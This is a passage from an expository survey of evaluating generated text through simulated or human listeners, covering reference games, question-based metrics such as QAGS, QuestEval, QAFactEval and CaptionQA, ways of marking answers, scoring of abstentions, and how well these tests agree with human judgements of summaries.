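The misleading texts took no extra writing because the 360 contexts form 180 pairs with the same swatches but different targets. A good description of the target in one context misleads the listener in the other, so the misleading texts are as fluent as the descriptive ones and differ only in which colour they lead the listener to choose.

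Three human listeners read each description and picked a swatch. Each pick scored 1 if it was the target and 0 otherwise. Two simulated listeners scored the same descriptions. Both use an LSTM, a type of neural network that processes a text word by word.

The literal listener turns a description into a region of colour space, with a centre *μ* and a matrix *Σ* that determines how much a difference in each direction counts. It gives a swatch of colour *f* the score −(*f* − *μ*)ᵀ*Σ*(*f* − *μ*), so swatches far from the centre get very low scores. It then converts the three swatches' scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Scores of −0.5, −2 and −6, for example, become probabilities of about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.003.

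The pragmatic listener approaches the problem from the speaker's side. Its network has learned to write descriptions, so it can estimate how probable a given description would be if each swatch in turn were the target. Bayes' rule converts these estimates into beliefs about the target:

*L*(*w* | *u*) = *P*(*u* | *w*) / Σ *P*(*u* | *w*′)

If the network would produce "dusty blue" with probability 0.006 for the first swatch, 0.003 for the second and 0.001 for the third, the first swatch gets a probability of 0.006/0.010, or 0.6. On descriptions from Monroe and colleagues' games, the literal listener ranked the target highest 76.5% of the time and the pragmatic listener 75.0%, compared with 33% for guessing.

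Newman and colleagues then numbered the quality categories from 1 to 3 and correlated them with the scores. The overlap metrics compared each text with about five reference descriptions of the same target:

| Measure | Pearson's *r* | Kendall's *τ* |
|---|---|---|
| Human listeners | 0.701 | 0.661 |
| Literal listener | 0.581 | 0.486 |
| Pragmatic listener | 0.554 | 0.444 |
| METEOR | 0.482 | 0.404 |
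| ROUGE-L | 0.441 | 0.378 |
| CIDEr | 0.401 | 0.340 |
| BLEU-1 (single words) | 0.363 | 0.290 |

Every listener did better than every overlap metric, and all the differences between the Pearson correlations were statistically significant. METEOR's use of synonyms probably helped it rank first among the overlap metrics.

The human correlation of 0.701 is better than it looks, because a score of 0 or 1 can't correlate perfectly with three categories. Even if people had always found the target from descriptive texts, never from misleading ones and half the time from ambiguous ones, the correlation would be only about 0.83. However, the researchers had already discarded descriptive texts that most listeners misunderstood, which accounts for part of the 0.701.

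The comparison also favours listeners in general, because the three categories are defined by which swatch a text picks out, and a listener's choice measures the same thing. The descriptions are also very short, which gives an overlap metric little to count. People in Monroe and colleagues' games averaged between 1.7 and 3.3 words per message, depending on how similar the colours were. The experiment is good evidence that overlap metrics can miss whether a text identifies the right thing, but much weaker evidence that a listener's score tracks quality in longer texts, which can go wrong in more ways than one choice can test.

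### What else affects the choice

The score counts every wrong choice against the text, even when the listener is at fault. Newman and colleagues acknowledge that no listener is perfect, but argue that theirs were good enough to tell the categories apart. That defence is fair if the listener's errors affect all the texts equally. But if a simulated listener has never learned the word "periwinkle", a system that uses it will lose marks for a description that most people would understand.

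The score is also unaffected by differences in wording that don't change the listener's choice. Newman and colleagues give the example "blue dark on click the", which gets full marks if the listener clicks on the dark blue swatch. Politeness and tone don't matter unless the evaluator includes them in the states that the listener has to recover. The reader's effort doesn't count either, although it was one of the main differences between Pfafflin's human and machine translations. Some researchers measure it separately. Belz and Gatt timed their readers and found significant differences between systems in reading time but not in error rates. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) reports the average number of words in a description as well as the listeners' success rate, which partly restores the cost term from RSA.

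The scores also don't measure whether a system can produce varied descriptions. Newman and colleagues point out that a program would score very well if it merely looked up an old description for each context, so they recommend measuring diversity separately.

Ambiguous texts cause a different difficulty. A description that fits two of the three swatches ought to score about 0.5, but one person's click can score only 0 or 1. Averaging many people's clicks would solve this. A simulated listener could in principle give 0.5 directly, but the literal listener mostly gave scores near 0 or 1. Newman and colleagues attribute this to its training, which rewarded confident answers. The pragmatic listener's probabilities were more spread out, though it gave many ambiguous texts high scores. *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (2021) also found simulated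 listeners overconfident, and found that a group of them was better calibrated, meaning that its confidence was closer to its actual accuracy.

Apart from the text itself, the choice of alternatives has the biggest influence on whether a listener answers correctly. "Blue" works well as a description when the other swatches are red and green, but poorly when one of them is also blue. Monroe and colleagues varied how similar the colours were, and found that human listeners were right 97% of the time when all three were far apart, 90% when one distractor was close to the target, and 83% when all three were close together. Accuracy fell even though speakers wrote longer descriptions in the harder contexts.

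The same texts can score very differently depending on the alternatives. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied a tool that writes English explanations of a language model's internal activations. Listeners had to decide which account of a conversation matched the explanation or the activations behind it. A score of 0% meant they did no better than with evidence from the wrong conversation, and 100% meant a perfect ranking. For one of the models, listeners scored 58 to 74% when the alternatives came from other conversations, but about 18% at best when the alternatives were copies of the true account with one or two details changed. A listener that read the conversation itself scored at least 92%, so the details were in the conversation, but the explanations had mostly lost them.

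Distractors can also give the answer away. *LineupRL* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a listener's choices to train a system that describes graphs. Its first distractors were shuffled, reversed or spliced versions of the original series of numbers. The listener, a language model, picked the right series out of four 72.5% of the time without reading any description, because the altered series looked artificial. Without this no-text baseline, even an empty description would have looked informative. Real series with a similar average, spread, minimum and maximum made better distractors.

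### From choosing to answering questions

An evaluator can easily list three swatches, but not everything a hospital notice might say. To use a reference game, the evaluator would have to write many alternative notices, each differing in some detail that might matter. Asking the listener questions about the original notice makes these alternatives unnecessary.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, Groenendijk and Stokhof proposed in 1984 that the meaning of a question is a partition, a division of all possible states into non-overlapping groups called cells. Each cell contains the states in which the question has the same complete answer. For the question "On which day is the clinic closed?", all states in which the clinic is closed on Monday belong to one cell, whatever else is true in them. To answer the question, a listener only has to identify the cell that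 contains the actual state.

The score carries over with one change. The listener's probability for an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the states in its cell, and the evaluator takes minus the logarithm of that sum. Scontras and colleagues give an example in which someone talks about the price of a coffee. The price is $3, $7 or $1,000,000 and the buyer is either pleased or displeased, which makes six states. Suppose the buyer paid $7 and is displeased, and that the listener's beliefs after hearing about it are these:

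| State | Listener's probability |
|---|---|
| $7, displeased | 0.5 |
| $1,000,000, displeased | 0.3 |
| $7, pleased | 0.2 |
| The other three states | 0 |

The probability is 0.5 for the exact state, 0.8 for how the buyer feels, and 0.7 for the price, so the same text has a different score for each question. A text that is literally false can still score well. "I paid a million dollars for this coffee" communicates displeasure very effectively, and the wrong price doesn't matter if the only question is how the buyer feels.

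Nie, Cohn-Gordon and Potts (2020) applied this idea to photographs in *Pragmatic Issue-Sensitive Image Captioning*, using the summed probability to choose captions. To partition the photographs by a question, such as what colour a bird's wings are, one can group them by a label or by a program's answer to the question for each photograph.

A few questions together can distinguish many groups of states. In the hospital notice example, the clinic might be closed on any of five weekdays, patients might have to come instead on any of five, and the question about breakfast has two possible answers. A listener can show which of these 50 combinations they believe by answering three short questions. Ten yes/no questions can distinguish up to 1,024 (2¹⁰) groups of states.

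However, the result depends on how an evaluator combines the answers. The mistranslated notice averaged 70%, although only one reader in ten fully understood what to do, because averaging lets two easy successes make up for a dangerous failure. Adding logarithmic scores avoids this. If the shares of correct answers to the three questions (1, 1 and 0.1) are treated as one listener's probabilities, and the answers are independent, the scores add up to 0 + 0 + 2.30 = 2.30, which corresponds to a probability of 0.1 that all three answers are correct.

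Questions test only the distinctions that somebody thought to ask about. Nie and colleagues found that their system, when trying to identify the right cell, sometimes mentioned properties that belonged to other members of the cell. If the question concerns colour and shape, "a large red square" gets full marks for a small red square. They added a term to the score that favours captions compatible with everything in the cell. In a comprehension test, the evaluator can add a question about size but will still miss errors that no question covers.

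Some questions don't divide the possibilities into a simple partition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "If Ann is coming, will Bill come as well?" Replying truthfully that Ann isn't coming disposes of the question without answering it as the questioner intended, and a simple partition can't represent that difference. A question about a notice can have the same problem. "If the clinic is closed on my day, when should I come?" has no ordinary answer for a patient whose appointment is on a day when the clinic is open.

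An abstention isn't a cell either, because it describes the listener's uncertainty and not the world. If a notice leaves out the instruction about breakfast, a reader with no other information might give each answer a probability of 0.5, for a score of 0.69. If the notice almost convinces a reader that breakfast is allowed, and that reader gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.05, the score is 3.00. A test that gives marks only for right answers gives these two readers the same mark.

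## How is a question-answering test built and scored?

To build a question-answering test, an evaluator decides what the text must convey, writes questions about it, throws out the bad ones and chooses a listener. The listener answers from the candidate text alone, and the evaluator marks the answers and averages the marks. Each step can add errors unrelated to the candidate text.

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, expressed the idea as a general formula. If *X* is the source and *Y* the candidate, the score is:

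E[*D*(*p*(*A* | *Q*, *X*), *p*(*A* | *Q*, *Y*))]

Here *p*(*A* | *Q*, *X*) is the probability that the listener gives to each answer *A* to a question *Q* after reading the source, and *p*(*A* | *Q*, *Y*) is the same after reading the candidate. *D* measures how similar the two sets of probabilities are, so a higher score is better, and E is the average over all the questions one might ask. Nobody can ask them all. In practice the evaluator asks *n* questions, takes the listener's most likely answer to each, and calculates:

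Score = (1/*n*) Σ *D*(*a*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ)

Each question *i* has two answers, *a*ᵢ from the candidate and *b*ᵢ from the source. If the evaluator already has an answer key, *b*ᵢ comes from the key instead.

Wang and colleagues generated their questions from the candidate, which tests whether its statements are true. Questions generated from the source test whether the reader learns what is in the source. Suppose the translation of the hospital notice drops the instruction about eating. Questions generated from the translation will not cover that instruction, so the translation will get full marks. If the translation instead adds an invented sentence about parking, questions from the source will miss it. *QuestEval* (2021) therefore uses both kinds of question. As Wang and colleagues point out, a complete copy of the source would score perfectly either way, so the evaluator has to limit the length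 separately.

### Deciding what the text must convey

In *CaptionQA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a caption can replace its image, because search and recommendation systems often work from captions. They covered everyday photographs, documents, online product pages, and scenes in which a robot might have to act. For each domain, GPT-5 drafted a list of what captions should convey, and human experts merged, cut and corrected the entries. The final lists have 25 broad categories and 69 subcategories, such as the colour of an object or the labels on a chart's axes.

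A program can build a test without experts by picking phrases from a reference text and treating each one as the answer to a question. Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth (2020), in *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality*, compared several ways of picking phrases from news summaries. They measured how much each way covered of the content identified by the Pyramid Method, in which experts mark the separate pieces of information that summaries share. Questions about named people, places and organisations covered 57% of these pieces. Asking about every short noun phrase covered 91%, but took about 29 questions per summary instead of 12.

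Even then, the questions miss some information. From "A Turkish novelist was arrested", the program asks who was arrested, and no question tests the novelist's nationality. Verbs and negations are a bigger problem. *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* (Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett, 2022) reports that about a quarter of the wrong words in news summaries lay outside any noun phrase or name. In the leaflet that should read "do not take this medicine with milk", the noun phrases are "this medicine" and "milk", so a program might ask, "What should you not take this medicine with?" A listener who has read only the faulty version, "do take this medicine with milk", should abstain. But a model that looks for the most likely phrase may well answer "milk" and get full marks.

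### Writing questions and discarding the bad ones

For every image and subcategory in CaptionQA, three models (GPT-5, GPT-4o and o4-mini) wrote multiple-choice questions, each with one correct answer. To find questions that a model could answer without the image, the researchers had a text-only model, Qwen2.5-72B, attempt each question ten times, with the options in a new order each time. They dropped a question if the model's accuracy on it exceeded a threshold slightly above chance.

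Next, a program turned each remaining question into a vector, grouped near-duplicates about the same image, and kept the most central question in each group. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered the questions from the image, with extra options to mark a question as ambiguous, unanswerable or unsuitable. If both models chose the expected answer, the question went straight into the test. People reviewed the rest and corrected or deleted the faulty ones. This process reduced the number of questions people had to review by more than 90%.

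To measure the effect of this last check, the researchers sampled 50 questions per domain before and after it:

| Domain | Accurate questions before | Accurate questions after |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 86% | 97% |
| Documents | 88% | 99% |
| Product pages | 88% | 100% |
| Robot scenes | 86% | 95% |

With samples this small, any one figure could be several points off, but the improvement is similar in all four domains. The finished test has 33,027 questions about 657 images, or about 50 per image. According to Yang and colleagues, adding another domain with 10,000 questions would cost $40 to $60 in model fees and take about one day of an expert's time.

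Asking more questions about each text makes the score more reliable, but each added question helps less. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, Wang and colleagues found that their score's correlation with human judgements of accuracy was 0.42 with five questions, 0.55 with twenty and 0.58 with fifty. An evaluator can also write questions after seeing the candidate texts, to target the points on which they differ.

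Test builders can deal with the no-text baseline by discarding guessable questions, or they can keep them, measure the baseline and take it into account, as Pfafflin did with the engineers who saw no translation. Discarding guessable questions makes a correct answer better evidence that the text conveyed something. But it also removes some sound questions, because a model guessing at random among four options will get at least four of ten attempts right 22% of the time.

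A more serious drawback is that people can often guess the facts that a bad text gets wrong. In the hospital example, seven out of ten people knew without reading the notice that they shouldn't eat breakfast, so a filter for guessable questions would have removed the breakfast question, the only one that revealed the mistranslation. A text can make readers abandon a correct belief, and a test made up only of facts that nobody could guess will rarely detect this.

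A filter may also miss questions that a better guesser could answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. It was right 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a widely used test with ten options per question, where chance is 10%. Before this training, the same model scored 23% when prompted to guess. On MMMU-Pro, which asks about images, the trained model scored 51% without seeing the question or the image.

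The correct answer seems especially easy to guess when language models write the options. The trained model scored 39% on MMLU, which draws on human examinations, but 61% on a version whose questions and options were both written by a language model. Language models also wrote CaptionQA's options, and its filter relied on prompting alone, so some shortcuts may remain. These shortcuts would probably raise every caption's score, which does little harm when comparing captions but exaggerates how much each one conveys.

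Asking a model to rate the questions would be a weaker check than asking it to answer them. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ErrEval*, found that the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-3 gave the top mark for answerability to 84% of the generated questions that people had rated poorly. When another program first listed a question's defects, such as vagueness or asking for information that the passage doesn't mention, the figure fell only to 72%.

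### Choosing a listener

Every score depends on the listener, so Yang and colleagues compared four language models on several measures before choosing Qwen2.5-72B. Its results were as follows:

- With an empty caption, where a listener should abstain, it abstained 92.6% of the time.
- On a fixed set of captions from many systems, it answered 69.0% of the questions correctly.
- Its accuracy varied by only 0.02 percentage points over three runs.
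- It answered about 21 questions per second, so the whole test took 25 minutes on a single processor.

GPT-5 was slightly better with the empty caption and slightly more accurate, but it was about a hundred times slower and would have needed nearly two days for each set of captions. The comparison doesn't show whether people would understand the same captions equally well.

An empty caption is also easier for a listener than a real one. Real captions mention many of the right objects but leave out the detail in question, so the listener has to notice that the answer is missing. Deutsch and colleagues trained their listener on Wikipedia passages, where half the questions had no answer in the text. It recognised answerable questions there with an F₁ score of 92 out of 100. F₁ combines the share of its "answerable" judgements that were right with the share of answerable questions that it found.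 On news summaries from a 2008 competition, which contained the answers to only 14% of the questions, its F₁ score fell to 52.

Later models have not entirely solved this. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o correctly judged whether a Wikipedia passage answered a question 84.9% of the time, and 86.3% of the time when given a list of the question's possible defects.

*QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of letting the listener abstain. Its test generates questions from a summary, has a listener answer them from the source article, and scores each abstention as 0. The test distinguished accurate summaries from inaccurate ones with a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on the two groups) of 77.5%. Balanced accuracy fell to 72.1% when the listener's best guesses replaced its abstentions. An inaccurate summary often attaches a name from the article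 to the wrong event, so a listener that has to guess may pick the same name and make the error look like a match.

Fabbri and colleagues found that replacing the answering model with others changed the result by less than two points, but they used the same model throughout to decide when to abstain. This may explain why their finding seems to contradict Deutsch and colleagues, who considered answering a bottleneck. Together, the two experiments suggest that recognising that an answer is missing is harder than finding one that is there.

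### Marking the answers

A multiple-choice answer can be scored without interpretation, but the options can help the listener. If the name of a day is garbled in a notice, a listener may work it out only after seeing "Monday" among the options, which a patient at home would not have.

Chandak and colleagues compared models' marks on multiple-choice and open-answer versions of difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The two sets of marks agreed only weakly, with a Scott's π of 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In most of the disagreements, the model chose the right option but couldn't find the answer without the options.

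Open answers avoid this, but someone or something has to decide whether two answers mean the same. Exact match gives 1 if the answers are identical, apart from small differences such as capital letters, and 0 otherwise. Word F₁ gives partial credit for shared words. If *P* is the share of the listener's words that are in the expected answer, and *R* is the share of the expected words that the listener used, then:

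F₁ = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

Word F₁ can be too lenient. If the expected answer is "5 mg" and the listener replies "50 mg", the answers share one of their two words, so *P*, *R* and F₁ are all 0.5, even though the dose is ten times too large. Word F₁ can also be too strict. In *Benchmarking Answer Verification Methods for Question Answering-Based Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch and Roth (2022) give an example in which the expected answer is "emergency responders" and the listener replies "paramedics". Exact match and word F₁ both give 0. BERTScore, which compares word vectors, gives 0.20, and LERC, a model trained on 40,000 human ratings of pairs of answers, gives 0.62.

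Deutsch and Roth then compared the four methods with their own judgements of whether two answers meant the same, using 200 pairs from each of three sources. The figures below are the percentages of pairs that each method classified correctly:

| Method | 2008 summaries and references | Newer summaries and references | Newer summaries and source articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving the commoner verdict | 51.5 | 78.5 | 56.5 |
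| Exact match | 64.5 | 78.5 | 76.0 |
| Word F₁ | 84.0 | 79.5 | 91.0 |
| BERTScore | 81.0 | 79.5 | 82.5 |
| LERC | 85.0 | 88.0 | 88.5 |

Word F₁ works well for comparing answers from a summary with answers from its source article, because summarisation systems copy many phrases. It does worse between newer summaries and human references, which use different words for the same things. Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth had found that matching words can miss many correct answers. On the 2008 summaries, when the summary contained an answer and their listener gave one, a person judged 84% of the listener's answers correct. Exact match accepted only 31%, and the average word F₁ was 47%.

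But better marking doesn't always improve the whole test. On the newer summaries, Deutsch and Roth also tried counting every answer as correct unless the listener abstained. The scores agreed with human ratings of the summaries about as well as those from the best marking method. The summaries contained few false statements, so if the listener found an answer, it was usually right. With the hospital notice, this shortcut would count the wrong answers that nine out of ten readers gave about breakfast as correct.

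A model that decides whether one statement follows from another can also mark the answers. *TRUE* (2022) describes a test called Q² that compares each pair of answers in this way. More recently, evaluators have given a general language model the question, the expected answer and the listener's answer, and asked whether the two answers match. On the mathematics problems, Chandak and colleagues found that a model with only 1.7 billion parameters agreed almost perfectly with the checking program when it had the expected answer (π = 0.97). DeepSeek-V3, which is almost 400 times larger, reached 0.98 with the expected answer but only 0.72 without it.

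How well a language model marks answers depends on how precise the answers are. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), GPT-5 and a fixed set of rules gave the same verdict on 99.3% of about 70,000 whole-number answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which uses legal questions, a language model and human markers gave the same verdict on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. In almost all the disagreements, people accepted an answer that the marking model rejected, for example because it was consistent with the facts but not specific enough.

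A marker also relies on the answer key. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that models marking from a key alone give low scores to correct answers that the key omits. Averaging several models' scores doesn't help if they all make this mistake. Open questions therefore have to be specific. When Chandak and colleagues turned two multiple-choice tests into open ones, they had to discard more than half of the questions, many of which made sense only with the options. They didn't test whether a listener could gain marks by giving a vague answer or several answers at once.

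### How much is an abstention worth?

CaptionQA adds the option "Cannot answer from the caption" to every question except yes/no questions. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. Choosing the added option scores 1/*K* + 0.05, where *K* is the number of ordinary options. With four ordinary options, that is 0.30, slightly more than the average of 0.25 from random guessing.

Examiners sometimes use negative marking instead, which gives 0 for an abstention and takes marks away for a wrong answer. With four options the usual penalty is 1/3, because a random guess then earns (1/4) × 1 − (3/4) × (1/3) = 0 on average. Suppose a listener answers ten such questions from each of two captions. The cautious caption leads to six correct answers and four abstentions, and the bold one to seven correct answers and three wrong ones:

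| Rule | Correct | Abstention | Wrong | Cautious caption | Bold caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| CaptionQA | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Negative marking | 1 | 0 | −1/3 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Which of the two captions ranks higher depends on how bad the evaluator considers a wrong belief. Plain accuracy gives a wrong belief the same score as ignorance, while negative marking deducts a third of what a right belief earns.

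For questions with four options, subtracting 0.30 from every mark and dividing by 0.70 puts CaptionQA's rule on the same scale as these. A correct answer still scores 1, an abstention now scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −0.43. Yang and colleagues wanted to favor caution because they prefer a caption that says less to one that confidently misleads. But the size of the penalty depends on the number of options. With two options, an abstention earns 0.55 before rescaling, and the same calculation gives −1.22 for a wrong answer. The penalty is almost three times as large as with four options, although the number of options does not affect the harm a mistake would cause.

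An evaluator could instead start from the harm a wrong belief does. If a correct belief is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −*c*, a listener who is right with probability *p* gains *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average by answering, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). For a medicine leaflet, one might decide that a wrong belief does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good. A listener should then answer only when more than 90% sure, and three wrong answers would cancel out 27 correct ones.

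Giving credit for abstentions also raises the bottom of the scale. On four-option questions, a listener that always abstains scores 30%, even if the caption is blank. Gemini 2.5 Pro's very short captions scored 54%, which is much closer to 30% than to 100%, so the score doesn't mean that they conveyed half of the information. It is therefore useful to publish the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions as well as the combined score. Very short captions mostly failed by leaving things out, as the listener abstained on more than 70% of the questions about spatial relations in photographs and about text on product pages.

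### How much did captions lose?

Yang and colleagues tested 24 models that write captions. Asked simply to "Describe this image in detail", GPT-5 had the highest combined score, at 90.3%. To find out how much the captions had lost, they also had some of the models answer the questions directly from the images. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy were lost when the listener had only the caption:

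| Captioning model | Photographs | Documents | Product pages | Robot scenes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 13.8 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.0 | 10.1 | 5.0 | 15.8 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 4.9 | 17.0 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.4 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 29.1 | 16.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 34.1 | 28.7 | 25.0 | 41.8 | 32.4 |

The leading commercial models of 2025 lost between 9.2 and 16.4 points. Models that understood images about equally well could also write captions that differed greatly in how well the listener could answer from them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much smaller LLaVA-OneVision-7B were only 1.1 points apart when they answered from the images, but 17.2 points apart when the listener answered from their captions.

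Some of the loss may be due to mistakes by Qwen2.5-72B, which answered the questions when there was only a caption. When the image was available, each captioning model answered for itself. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also helped select the questions, most of which were included because both models had answered them as expected from the image. This partly explains why GPT-5 scored nearly 98% with the images. GPT-5's loss may therefore look larger relative to the other models' losses than it would on questions selected without its help.

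Lengthening captions from about 20 words to more than 300 raised accuracy by 34 points on average, but adding another 150 words raised it by less than half a point. The prompt that listed the test's categories produced the longest captions, but accuracy was 10.8 points lower than with the prompt for a very long description. GPT-5, for instance, went through the list item by item and gave less information about each one.

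### When a question repeats the text's mistakes

Kamoi and colleagues checked whether the failed questions in a question-answering test show which parts of a text are wrong, which would make the test useful for more than a score. They studied QuestEval and QAFactEval, which both generate questions from a summary and answer them from the source article. On news summaries in which people had marked every wrong word, both tests located errors less accurately than a simple program that flags any noun, adjective, pronoun or number missing from the article.

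The main reason is that the questions repeat the summary's mistakes. One summary correctly mentioned that the writer collected matchbox labels, but added an invented detail, "for the past 15 years". To test the phrase "matchbox labels", a program generated the question "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" The article didn't mention 15 years, so a perfect listener would abstain, and the test would mark the correct phrase "matchbox labels" as an error.

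In one set of very short summaries, 93% of the questions QAFactEval generated from inaccurate summaries contained an invented detail. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, QAFactEval recognised 93% of the correct phrases when the question contained no mistake, but only 65% when it contained an invented detail.

Shorter questions repeat fewer mistakes but can be ambiguous. For a summary that mentioned heavy rain in Cambridgeshire, the shortest question was "Where was there heavy rain?" The article also reported rain in Norfolk and Lincolnshire, so a listener could give a correct answer that didn't match the summary's.

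To test whether better questions would solve the problem, Kamoi and colleagues had people write 2,186 questions of different lengths about 150 summaries. The short, medium and long questions all located errors about as badly as the automatic ones. Choosing the best question for each phrase helped considerably, but that requires already knowing where the errors are.

The overall score is affected much less. A question can repeat a mistake only if the summary contains one, so wrongly rejecting correct phrases lowers a score that should be low anyway. Fabbri and colleagues found that the question writer with the longest questions, about 17 words each instead of 10, was best at telling accurate summaries from inaccurate ones. Such a test can be useful for deciding which summaries to reject, but an editor who corrects only the phrases it flags may delete true statements and leave false ones.

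CaptionQA avoids this problem because its questions come from the images, so mistakes in a caption can't affect them. It also includes questions about objects one might expect in a photograph that aren't there, which catch some invented objects. But if a caption invents an object that no question mentions, its score stays the same.

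## How well do these tests agree with human judgements of summaries and translations?

Researchers have studied automatic comprehension tests mainly on summaries. Questions written from the source or from a reference summary reveal what the candidate leaves out, and questions written from the candidate reveal what it gets wrong. Six tests from 2019 to 2021 use these two directions as follows:

| Test | Questions come from | Listener answers from | What it looks for |
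|---|---|---|---|
| APES (2019) | Reference summary | Candidate | Omissions |
| FEQA (2020) | Candidate | Source | False statements |
| QAGS (2020) | Candidate | Source | False statements |
| QAEval (2020) | Reference summary | Candidate | Omissions |
| QuestEval (2021) | Source and candidate | The other text | Both |
| QAFactEval (2021) | Candidate | Source | False statements |

APES blanks out the names in a reference summary, and a model tries to fill the gaps using the candidate summary. QAEval, by Deutsch and colleagues, asks about all short noun phrases, so it also works on summaries with few names. FEQA and QAGS, the latter by Wang and colleagues, ask about names and key phrases in the candidate. According to *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), this makes them easier to interpret than methods that score whole sentences, but computationally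 intensive.

QuestEval merges both directions into one score. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) describes QAFactEval as similar to the half of QuestEval that checks for false statements. Fabbri and colleagues, who built QAFactEval, deliberately left out the other half. A one-sentence summary of a long report can be accurate and still leave most questions about the report unanswered, so a merged score may conflate accuracy with relevance.

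An evaluator can also check the test itself. In *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025), GPT-3.5-Turbo writes questions and an answer key from a summary, then answers the questions from that same summary. If it did both steps perfectly, all its answers would match the key, so any mismatches are the model's own errors.

### Agreement on what a summary leaves out

Deutsch and colleagues tested QAEval on two summarisation competitions and on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. In the 2008 competition, 58 systems each summarised 48 sets of documents, and experts rated every summary from 1 to 5 for how well it met a stated information need. For the newspaper articles, three experts rated the relevance of 16 systems' summaries of 100 articles. The table shows Spearman's *ρ* between each measure and these ratings:

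| Measure | 2008, systems | 2008, single summaries | CNN/Daily Mail, systems | CNN/Daily Mail, single summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid Method (experts) | 0.88 | 0.59 | – | – |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| APES | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| QAEval, exact match | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.23 |
| QAEval, word F₁ | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.29 |

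QAEval's rankings of systems that summarize newspaper articles agreed with human judgements far better than ROUGE's did. On the 2008 data, QAEval was only slightly better than ROUGE, but it did as well as the experts' Pyramid Method. When scoring individual summaries, it was at best slightly better than ROUGE.

Deutsch and colleagues attribute the gap to the number of questions. QAEval asked about 110 questions per summary in the 2008 data, but more than 5,000 per system, enough for the listener's random mistakes to cancel out. To estimate how much these mistakes mattered, they had a person answer the questions and mark the answers for a small part of the 2008 data. The Pearson correlation for single summaries rose from 0.31 to 0.58, close to the Pyramid Method's 0.63. With only ten sets of documents and four systems, none of these differences was statistically significant, and the same experiment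 on newspaper summaries showed no clear gain.

QAEval ranked systems better with questions written by a model than with questions written by an expert, by at least 0.05 in Spearman's *ρ*. The model's questions copied most of the original sentence, and Deutsch and colleagues suspect that the extra words helped the listener find matching passages. If so, part of QAEval's agreement with the experts comes from shared wording, which is what ROUGE measures.

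QAEval and ROUGE still differ a good deal. Across the 2008 summaries, the variants of ROUGE correlated with each other at 0.80 or more, but with QAEval's F₁ score at only about 0.62. Deutsch and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both.

### Agreement on what a summary gets wrong

An evaluator can also look for false statements without asking questions, by using an entailment model to estimate how likely it is that one sentence supports another. Fabbri and colleagues give an example in which both this method and QAFactEval catch an error. The article reads "The Knicks beat the Rockets. The fans were excited." and the summary reads "The Knicks beat the Bucks." The entailment model compares the summary with each sentence of the article and keeps the highest probability of support, which is only 0.08. QAFactEval generates the question "Who did the Knicks beat?", finds the answer "the Rockets"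 in the article, and scores its similarity to "the Bucks" at 0.20.

Fabbri and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets in which people had labelled summaries as accurate or inaccurate. QAFactEval had an average balanced accuracy of 77.8%, compared with 75.7% for the best entailment model and 68.2% for QuestEval. A combination of QAFactEval and an entailment model, trained on some of the human labels, reached 79.5%. Only this combination beat earlier methods by a statistically significant margin.

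Combining the methods helps because they make different mistakes. One accurate summary reported that Paul Merson, a football pundit, was unhappy with Andros Townsend's call-up to the England squad. The entailment-based method rejected it, probably because the summary used words that weren't in the article, but QAFactEval found the matching answer. For an article about the band Twisted Sister, QAFactEval's listener wrongly classified the question of who would perform two shows as unanswerable from the article, while the entailment-based method correctly accepted the sentence.

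For individual summaries, QAFactEval's correlation with human ratings depended heavily on the kind of summary. It was between 0.61 and 0.68 on three sets of CNN and Daily Mail summaries, but between 0.29 and 0.44 on three sets from XSum, whose summaries are very short and freely worded. On one XSum set, QuestEval's correlation was 0.45, while QAFactEval's was 0.29.

### Comparisons with newer methods

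By 2025, QAFactEval had fallen behind. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, collected summaries of six kinds of documents by eight systems and compared several automatic methods with human evaluation. AlignScore and MiniCheck are models trained to check whether a source supports a statement. G-Eval and FineSurE have a language model judge the summary directly. The correlations were as follows, with a simple average added:

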